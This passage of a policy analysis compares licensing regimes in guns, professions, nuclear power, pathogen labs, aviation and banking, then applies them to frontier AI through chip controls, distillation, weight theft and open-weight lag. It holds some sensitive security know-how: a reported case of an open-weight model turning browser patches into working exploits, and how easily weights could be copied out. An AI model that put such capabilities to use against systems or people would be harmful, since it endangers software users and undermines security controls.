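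None of these studies measured how many people gave up on buying a handgun, but there is some evidence that screening mattered. Webster and colleagues report that the share of Missouri's crime guns originally sold inside the state rose from just over half to about 70% after the repeal. This suggests that the permit law had stopped some criminals, or people buying for them, from getting guns at local shops. Training probably mattered less, since a safety course is unlikely to change the mind of someone who wants a gun to commit murder.

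### Licensed professions

Licensing laws now cover nearly 30% of US workers, including electricians and interior designers, according to NBER's *Consumers Value Reviews and Prices More Than They Do Licenses*. The economist Morris Kleiner puts the share in the early 1950s at about 5%.

Licensing reduces the number of people in an occupation. Blair and Chung (2019) compared areas on either side of state borders where only one state licensed an occupation, and estimated that licensing cut the number of workers by 17% to 27%. Comparing neighbouring areas helps rule out regional differences in demand, but it doesn't show whether the missing workers would have been bad at the job.

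Stricter licensing often seems to raise prices without raising quality. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) compared the dental records of new US Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with different licensing rules for dentists. Recruits from stricter states didn't have healthier teeth, although dental care cost more there.

Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues studied a large website where people hire plumbers, painters and other tradespeople in *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2024). Customers' choices depended more on reviews than on whether the site had verified a licence. Where state licensing rules were stricter, customers had fewer tradespeople to choose from and paid more, but they didn't give higher ratings or return to the site more often.

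Ratings are a poor measure of rare disasters. A customer can see whether an electrician was polite and whether the lights work, but not whether the wiring will start a fire in ten years. The study is good evidence that licensing adds little where customers can judge the work themselves, but much weaker evidence about hidden dangers.

Midwifery in the early twentieth century was dangerous in ways that patients couldn't easily judge. US states and cities started licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and Anderson, Brown, Charles and colleagues (2020) used those differences to estimate that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by 6% or 7%. Many midwives had no formal training and basic hygiene saved lives, so licensing authorities knew what to require and could check whether applicants had learned it.

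Licensing can also remove the weakest candidates without improving the rest. Larsen, Ju, Kapor and colleagues (2020) found that stricter rules for US secondary-school teachers raised the bottom of the quality range. But they measured quality by how selective a teacher's college was, which may have little to do with how well the teacher taught.

Kleiner's later findings are more mixed than the dental study's. Kleiner and Soltas (2023) compared occupations that some states license and others don't. They estimated that customers valued licensed services more highly, enough to offset about 80% of the higher price, but that workers and customers together still lost about 12% of what the occupation was worth to them. That loss is an average for such occupations, so it may not apply to surgeons, whom every state licenses, or to pilots, whom the federal government licenses.

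### Nuclear reactors under fewer owners

From the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. Companies such as Exelon and Entergy came to run large fleets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to approve each transfer, but its safety rules applied equally to all reactors. Comparing the transferred reactors with the others therefore tests the effect of new owners and incentives under the same licensing system.

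Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at the two groups of reactors. The measures included fires, workers' radiation exposure, serious NRC enforcement actions, and unplanned events that could have started an accident. Hausman concluded that safety improved after the sales, even though the reactors generated more electricity. In a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), Hausman wrote more cautiously that safety didn't worsen and may have improved.

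Hausman's explanation is that an owner selling power in a competitive market loses money whenever a reactor is idle, and safety problems often force a shutdown. A utility with regulated prices could pass more of that cost on to its customers.

This comparison is stronger than a before-and-after study because nationwide changes in technology or inspection would affect both groups. But the sales changed an owner's incentives, size and experience at once, so the comparison can't show that having fewer operators made reactors safer. None of the reactors melted down, so the study measures warning signs rather than catastrophes.

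The industry also inspects itself. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit and grade each plant about every two years. Chief executives see the grades, but the public doesn't. The industry's insurer also charges badly run plants more. In 1987, after the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant because operators had been sleeping on duty, INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

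The political scientist Joseph Rees called nuclear power companies "hostages of each other", because a serious accident at one could turn the public against all of them. Competitors therefore had a reason to inspect each other honestly. AI companies would have the same reason only if they expected one company's accident to bring strict rules for everyone.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the 2000s. INPO probably helped, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same period, and there was no comparison group of reactors without peer inspection. Both bodies missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had considered ordering the plant to shut down for inspection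 by the end of 2001, but gave it until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that the owner's costs had influenced this decision.

### Laboratories with dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* that no law stopped him from having them. Harris eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud for using a fake laboratory letterhead. From 1997, US laboratories had to register to send or receive certain pathogens, but not to keep those they already had. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory with the bacterium, and the list it received was probably incomplete.

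Since 2003, a laboratory has had to register before possessing any of the listed "select agents", which include anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. The Federal Select Agent Program inspects the laboratory, and the FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access.

The number of registered organisations fell from more than 400 at the end of 2012 to 291 in 2015 and 230 in 2024. The table compares the first annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program (2016) with the one for 2024.

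| | 2015 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered organisations | 291 | 230 |
| Possible exposures at registered organisations | 90 | About 41 |
| Their workers who received medical checks or treatment | 196 | 69 |
| Possible exposures at unregistered laboratories | 111 | 190 |
| Their workers who received medical checks or treatment | 712 | 876 |

Registered organisations reported 83 releases in 2024, but about half of these seem to have posed little or no risk, which leaves about 41 possible exposures. If organisations had had accidents at the same rate in 2024 as in 2015, the fall in their number alone would have reduced possible exposures from 90 to 71. The larger fall suggests that the remaining organisations also had fewer accidents each.

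This is weak evidence that licensing made laboratories safer. The programme changed some of its categories between the reports, and neither report measures how much dangerous work the laboratories did. There is also no comparison group, because every US laboratory that wants to keep these pathogens has to register.

The number of reported incidents also depends on reporting habits. HHS and USDA, the health and agriculture departments that run the programme, received 83 reports of theft, loss or release between February 2003 and the end of 2006, but Morse gives a total of 727 for 2004 to 2010. The increase probably came from better reporting rather than from laboratories becoming that much more dangerous, and better reporting can make a safer system look worse.

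The number of licensees seems to have fallen because organisations withdrew, rather than because regulators expelled unfit ones. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 105 organisations withdrew between 2015 and 2024. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the pathogens, and the programme revoked no registrations that year. Scientists have complained that the rules make research more expensive, so some careful laboratories may have left because of the cost. Licensing hadn't stopped the field from growing earlier. *Oversight Without Obstruction* reports that the US had two laboratories at the highest containment level before 1990 and added three in the next decade. By 2008, ten more were open, under construction or planned.

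Checks on individuals rarely lead to a refusal. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, and the FBI identified 18 people who couldn't have access, most of them because of their immigration status or a criminal conviction. These figures don't count people who never applied because they expected to fail. A records check is also a poor defence against a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters were posted by Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist who worked with anthrax every day.

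Most possible exposures now happen outside the licensing system. A hospital laboratory may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and only later find that it contains a select agent. These laboratories are exempt because they don't set out to work with such pathogens, so stricter conditions for registered organisations don't make them safer.

Well-run government laboratories also made serious mistakes. In June 2014, a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) treated anthrax bacteria with a process staff thought would kill them, then sent samples to less secure laboratories. According to CDC, a scientist discovered the problem eight days later, when bacteria grew on a test plate. PBS's *Following anthrax, bird flu incidents, CDC reviews lab safety protocol* reported that about 75 workers may have been exposed.

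The investigation also revealed that a CDC influenza laboratory had accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu virus with the much deadlier H5N1 strain and shipped it to another laboratory. CIDRAP's *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review* reports that forgotten vials in a Food and Drug Administration laboratory contained live smallpox virus. A year later, it emerged that an army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for more than a decade, believing it was dead.

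CDC helps to run the programme that licenses other laboratories, so expertise and good intentions weren't enough to ensure safety. The official record was also incomplete. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knew how many times between 2003 and 2015 laboratories had failed to kill pathogens they thought they had killed. The programme's reports also don't name the organisations that have accidents. Richard Ebright, a biosafety expert at Rutgers University, told WKYC that this makes the reports nearly useless to people who live nearby.

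No registered US laboratory's work with select agents has caused a reported illness in the general public since 2003. That is encouraging, but a record this short could easily miss the kind of outbreak that happens once in fifty years. Canada licenses a much wider range of work, at more than 1,000 facilities, according to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* reports that 781 people were exposed over about seven years, of whom 25 had confirmed or suspected infections. These figures can't show which country's system is better, because the two countries cover different pathogens and count exposures differently.

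### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before US airlines can fly it, but it lets selected Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing has far more engineers who understand its aircraft than the FAA could hire. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, about 1,500 Boeing employees were doing this work, and the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff.

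The MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but some of the FAA staff certifying the plane didn't know this. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. When that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

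A US House committee inquiry (2020) blamed the MAX crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy and on poor FAA oversight. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees working on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it, but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

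Having few competitors didn't remove the pressure to hurry. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 because it was about to lose a major customer to a new Airbus model. To compete, it promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 wouldn't need expensive simulator training. It agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the training turned out to be necessary. This gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS. Boeing and Airbus didn't hold back together, although the experiments on collusion suggested that pairs of firms can.

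Boeing is also the only US maker of large airliners. Boeing knows that losing FAA approval to build planes would hurt airlines, suppliers and US exports, so the threat of a smaller penalty is more believable. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited how many MAXs Boeing could build each month. A 2020 law had already required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do certification work and banned managers from interfering with them.

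The crashes don't show that licensing aircraft is useless or that delegation always fails. From February 2009 to January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger, and the FAA delegated work throughout that time. A case study can show how oversight broke down, but not how many crashes oversight prevented. In this case, it broke down because the regulator relied on the company both for information and for the industry's survival.

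### Whether protected banks take fewer risks

Banks need a licence, called a charter, and governments have often limited how many banks can compete in one place. Some economists think limiting competition makes banks safer, because a profitable, protected bank has a lot to lose if it fails. A struggling bank may gamble, especially if the government insures its deposits and will bear part of the loss.

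Keeley (1990) found support for this in the US. As states let in more competitors, banks' market power declined. Banks with less market power held less capital to absorb losses and paid higher interest on uninsured deposits, which suggests that investors considered them riskier.

Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) provide better evidence of cause and effect. In the late nineteenth century, founding a national bank required $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people, but $100,000 in a slightly larger one. Towns just above and below the 6,000 threshold were otherwise similar. Banks in towns with the lower requirement lent more, but they also took more risks and were more likely to fail. This supports the idea that protecting incumbents can make them more careful.

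Other evidence suggests that limiting competition can make banks less safe. Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) point out that banks with little competition can charge borrowers more, and that borrowers with expensive loans may take bigger risks to repay them. Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) found that losses on loans fell sharply after US states let banks open branches statewide, apparently because better-run banks took business from worse ones that the old limits had protected.

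Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006) studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that banking crises were less common where a few banks held most of the assets, but more common where regulations restricted competition. Large banks may have made crises less likely by spreading their loans over more places and industries, although other differences between the countries could also explain both results.

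For example, about 9,000 US banks failed in the early 1930s, during the Great Depression, while none of Canada's ten or so banks did. Canadian banks had branches across the country, so a bad harvest in one province couldn't ruin them. Most US banks had a single office, often because state law protected them from larger rivals. However, a very large bank can do much more damage when it fails than a small one can. A count of failures doesn't reflect this difference, and neither does the basic formula, which treats every catastrophe as equally bad.

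### Capture and its remedies

Regulatory capture happens when an authority serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense. In a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Companies lobby harder than customers because each company gains a lot from a favourable rule, while each customer loses only a little.

Practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board, which ordered people who weren't dentists to stop selling cheap teeth whitening. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by members of the profession it regulated could be subject to competition law unless the state actively supervised it.

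Regulators can be captured without bribery or bad intentions. They may depend on a company for information, hope to work for it later, or come to see problems the way its engineers do. This makes capture hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that claims of capture should include evidence that a rule harms the public and that the industry brought it about, not just that the rule suits the industry. By that standard, the dental board is a stronger case of capture than Davis-Besse, where the NRC may have honestly misjudged the danger.

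A restriction strategy can make regulatory capture more likely. A handful of large companies can coordinate their lobbying more easily than hundreds of small ones, and the regulator has fewer rivals to ask whether a company's claims are true. The regulator also finds it harder to punish a company that the country can't do without, as with Boeing.

One remedy is to separate safety regulation from promotion of the industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Davis-Besse case shows that a separate regulator may still consider a company's finances. Another remedy, which Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed, is to give public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and the power to take legal action themselves. Rules that make officials wait before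 joining the industry may also help, although they can discourage experts from working for the government.

Unusually good evidence supports changing who chooses and pays the inspectors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator on an experiment that changed this. For a random half of the factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories reduced their pollution.

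Because factories were assigned to the new system at random, other differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. However, the experiment tested the changes together, and measuring smoke from a chimney is much easier than judging whether an AI model is safe. The result is still a reason to worry about the White House agreement of December 2026, under which AI companies hire their own auditors.

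### When licensing reduced harm

Licensing worked best where the authority knew what safe practice looked like and could test for it. Midwives could learn hygiene, and a sheriff could look up a criminal record. An AI regulator could check whether a company secures its model weights or screens its staff. But it couldn't yet write a test that reliably shows whether a very capable model will stay under control, so a licence that depended on such a test might exclude some companies without making the licensed ones safe.

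Licensing also worked better when people couldn't easily get the same thing without a licence. Permit laws are weaker when buyers can drive to another state, and the select agent rules don't cover the hospitals where most exposures happen. A licence to train frontier models would have a similar gap if anyone could download an equally capable model from abroad.

Finally, the authority has to be able to refuse or revoke a license. A sheriff can deny one person a gun permit without harming anyone else, but the FAA can't easily shut down Boeing. Licensing a few giant AI companies would be more like regulating Boeing, especially if government agencies depended on their models.

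The evidence that protecting incumbents makes them careful comes mainly from banking, and even there it is mixed. Apart from that evidence, these cases give little reason to make a licence more expensive than safety requires.

### Borrowing from other industries for AI security

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, applied lessons from other US industries to protecting AI models. They compared security rules for nuclear reactors, chemical plants, the power grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. Only some of these rules involve a licence, but all require companies to prove they meet a standard.

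They concluded that such a system needs four things: an authority with enough power and expertise, clear requirements, a way of checking that companies meet them, and penalties or rewards that companies care about. The power grid's security and reliability standards were voluntary at first, and some companies ignored them until Congress made them enforceable in 2005. In health care, the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and was as low as 60 at one point, while data breaches and complaints rose.

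Letting companies vouch for themselves worked badly. Health regulators found widespread violations when they began to audit a sample of organisations. The US Defense Department let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity rules, but audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as two-step login. Many contractors now need an independent assessment. Outside checks can also fail. Some of the scanning tools used to certify payment systems missed known weaknesses.

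Slow approval can also undermine a licensing system. The federal programme that approves cloud computing services couldn't keep up with applications, so some agencies used services it hadn't approved. Detailed rules are easier to enforce but may encourage companies to meet the wording of the rules rather than their purpose, while flexible rules need more skilled inspectors. Flexible rules were also hard for small health care providers, which often lacked the expertise to assess their own risks.

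Mitch and colleagues describe, for AI, a mandatory government system, a programme that approves developers for federal use, an industry certificate and voluntary cooperation. They expect the mandatory system to provide the most security, including against attacks by foreign governments, but also to cost companies the most. Its requirements would depend on how dangerous a developer's models were, which should spare some small firms. An industry-run certificate would be cheaper, but the companies might set weak standards so that more would join.

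These rankings are a matter of judgement. So few organisations publish data on their security that Mitch and colleagues couldn't tell which existing system protects best. Their study is better evidence of how such rules fail than of how much they improve safety.

Frontier AI has fewer companies than most of these industries. Health regulators oversee more than a million organisations and can inspect only a tiny fraction of them, whereas an AI regulator could keep permanent inspectors at all five to ten US frontier developers, as the NRC does at every nuclear plant. Having so few companies makes it easier to check that each one is reliable, but harder to punish one that isn't.

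## Evidence on restricting who can build and run AI

The US will keep its small group of five to ten frontier developers only if newcomers struggle to catch up. The government uses chip controls to make this harder for Chinese companies. But when a developer publishes a finished model, many more people can run it, and chip controls do little to prevent that. So far, restrictions seem to have worked better at limiting who can build frontier models than who can run models a few months behind them.

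### Who can build a frontier model

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. In its data from May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored about 159, and Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a model within five points of it. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, all Chinese, were within ten points. The margins of error are several points wide, so the order within each group means little. On this evidence, at least four developers were at the frontier and at least three more were close behind.

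Few organizations can afford to train the most advanced AI models. The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. The final run is also only a small part of the total cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to final runs for models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research.

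Z.ai came close while spending much less. Its computing power for research cost $216 million in the year to June 2025, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent in 2024, though it may have spent more on its later models.

Chips are harder to obtain than money. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips. These factories depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print the finest circuits. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett therefore thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than chips already sold.

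China makes AI chips too, but not enough good ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and that production capacity is still a constraint. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

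### US chip controls since 2022

The US began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rules covered chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computed as fast as its restricted H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies trained models on H800s, and the US extended its controls to the H800 in October 2023. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the rules, then agreed that summer to let sales resume.

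In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with different conditions for different groups of countries. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026 it formally removed the rule and issued a narrower one, which covers data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

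"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. The government scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Barnett says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running the finished model takes only a few chips in a single cluster. The limit is therefore low enough to cover a frontier training run in one data centre, but a Chinese company could still rent plenty of chips under the limit to run a model.

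The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that these countries carry a higher-than-normal risk of chips being diverted elsewhere. US-headquartered companies don't need these licences if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

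The list shows where officials suspect smuggling, but not how much there is. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The low end might be enough for one frontier training run and the high end for several at once. Court cases reveal far fewer chips, since prosecutors can count only the ones they find out about. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case in which a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

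Renting chips abroad is legal below the new limit or with a licence, so it may matter more than smuggling. Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. That may not happen, because the government will consider licences case by case.

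Even if the forecast is right, the gap might grow less than it suggests. Suppose the frontier moves steadily and each new Moonshot model is as close to it on release day as before. If Moonshot released a model every twelve months instead of every six, its newest model would be three months older on average. The gap would grow more if the chip shortage also made each model weaker.

### Shortcuts to the frontier

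Distillation saves a follower from repeating the leader's experiments. If about nine tenths of OpenAI's research computing went to work other than final training runs, a company that already knew what worked could skip much of that work.

Denain and Wu looked in company accounts for signs that distillation saves developers research work. A company that copies another's model should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take up a larger share of its spending on research computing. Anthropic has said that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, drew more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. MiniMax's share was about 23%, compared with 10% at OpenAI. But the share at Z.ai, another Chinese developer, was only 12%, and MiniMax's falls to about the same level when its video models are excluded. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so the evidence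 that large-scale distillation happened is much stronger than the evidence of how much time or money it saved.

Anyone who stole the leading developer's model weights would have its model at once. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours. Bengio and colleagues' report mentions no publicly confirmed theft, but that is only mildly reassuring, because a thief would want to hide the theft and the company might not notice it.

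A theft would also be nearly impossible to undo. Even if the thief's government promised to delete the weights, other governments would have no reliable way to check that every copy was gone. Barnett cites this as a reason to restrict the training of dangerous models instead of trying to contain them afterwards. Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours such restrictions, but that doesn't affect how hard deletion is to verify.

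### What a higher price buys

Suppose that reproducing a dangerous capability from scratch costs $100 million today and that the cost falls tenfold every year. After three years, it will cost $100,000. A large company could afford it now, and a small criminal group could perhaps afford it in three years.

Now suppose that a chip control doubles the price. After three years the group would have to pay $200,000, and it would have to wait only another 3.6 months for the price to reach $100,000. In general, if the cost falls by a factor of r each year and a control multiplies it by m, the delay in years is

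log m / log r.

This formula doesn't include the starting price, so doubling the price delays any buyer with a fixed budget by the same few months. The table shows how strongly the delay depends on how fast the cost falls.

| Yearly fall in cost | Time from $100 million to $100,000 | Delay from doubling the price | Delay from raising it tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
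| 10-fold | 3 years | 3.6 months | 1 year |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 2 months | 6.7 months |

It is very uncertain how fast the computing power needed to train a model of fixed capability is falling. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the requirement halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. These figures exclude falling chip prices, which would reduce the cost of training further.

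Slowing the fall in cost would cause a longer delay than a one-off price rise. If the cost fell fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would take 4.3 years to reach $100,000, over 15 months longer. But much of the fall comes from better training methods, so a government would have to restrict research as well as chips. Barnett suggests that inspectors could track and interview the fairly small number of researchers able to advance the frontier. This would be intrusive, and it would stop working if AI systems could do the research themselves.

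Under a complete ban, unlike a price rise, a company can't get enough chips by paying more, so it has to wait until it can train the model on the chips it has. A rich company may therefore face a much longer delay than the table shows, as long as the ban holds.

The calculation also assumes that everybody has to reproduce the capability independently. If one developer pays $10 million to do so after the first year and publishes the weights, nobody else has to wait another two years, because they need only the hardware to run the model.

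### The price of running a finished model

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of running a model that reaches a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

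The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up. Other methods give slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices at a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. According to an estimate cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better algorithms alone cut the price of running open-weight models about 3.2-fold a year, with the rest of the decline coming from factors such as cheaper hardware and more competitive pricing.

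None of these figures should go into a calculation of what it takes to build a model. The 725-fold fall, for example, is in the price OpenAI charges its customers, whom it can monitor and cut off. The lower price let people do more with a closed model, but it didn't help them train a model or run one without supervision.

Lower running costs for open-weight models directly help attackers. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. If that cost fell 13-fold in a year, an attack would cost about $77. It might not fall that fast, because the cost of answering test questions is a poor guide to the cost of a long hacking task.

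### How far open models lag behind

Most estimates put the best open-weight models four to ten months behind the best closed ones, but some gaps are much longer because they measure something else. Epoch AI has compared general ability, hacking ability and ability on home computers. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate for hacking, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests. Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives Liang's figure.

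| What the gap measures | Length |
| --- | --- |
| General ability of the best open and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking ability, British estimate, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking ability, Epoch AI estimate, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Scores on tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Scores on tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| Open models that fit on a home graphics card, 2025 | Up to a year |
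| China's computing power compared with the US, according to Liang | 2 years |

The difference between public and private tests is a reason to distrust the shortest gaps between open and closed models. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, which may raise its score without making it equally good at new problems. If this helps open models more than closed ones, private tests measure the gap better.

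Liang's two-year figure is about chips. He said China has 5% of the computing power of the US. A company with a twentieth of the computing power could match today's frontier in two years if the computing power needed to do so fell about 4.5-fold a year, which is within the range Barnett cites. On tests, Chinese models are much less than two years behind, perhaps because their developers use chips more efficiently, learn from published research and distil American models.

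The gap also depends on the hardware available to run open models. Running the most capable ones at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Smaller groups can rent hardware or wait for a comparable model that runs on a home computer. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. That lag is shorter than the couple of years Toner allowed for defenders to prepare.

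However, these comparisons all start from the release of a closed model. Companies often test or use a model internally before selling it, so telling defenders early what it can do could give them more time.

### China's turn towards restriction

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the length of the gap depends heavily on the Chinese government. Cheung and Wang give three reasons why it has encouraged open release. Developers around the world improve the models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of chips. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to models whose weights they have. China's banks, ministries and army can run the models offline, without depending on a foreign company that might cut them off.

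Some Chinese scholars had argued for several years for limits on open models, and in 2026 officials began to discuss such limits with companies. At a roundtable held by a Chinese court in May, the scholar Chen Bing proposed sorting open models into three tiers. Developers would register basic models with the government, while frontier models would face export controls and a security review. Developers would generally not publish models that affect national security, or would release them only under strict limits.

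In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Yet later that month, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. President Xi Jinping also praised open source in a speech that month, while calling for better protection against loss of control.

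On 16 October China's government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools for finding software flaws.

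The draft would restrict open weights far less than a general ban would. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that open-source exports would face simpler licensing. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 around the time the draft appeared. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the draft's effect will depend largely on how officials define the models that need a licence.

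Webster thinks Beijing might go further if a Chinese model caused a serious cyberattack, or if someone showed that AI could help make a new pathogen. Chinese officials may also expect US companies to encounter new dangers first, which would give China about six months to block similar releases. That would work only for dangers that become obvious within that time. If people took a year to discover that a model could help make a pathogen, an open model with the same ability would already be on thousands of computers.

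### What the law can reach

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can require safety tests, demand a licence or forbid release. Few enough developers are near the frontier to make this practical. The US currently has no general rule of this kind for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the most advanced closed weights, but it exempted published ones, so a developer could have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights.

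Closed models used over the internet raise a different legal problem, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. The June 2026 controls on two of Anthropic's models raised the question of whether sending an answer to a foreign user counts as an export. The Harvard Law Review describes this question as unsettled.

A law requiring licenses for model weights could also face the free-speech objections that encryption controls met in the 1990s. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

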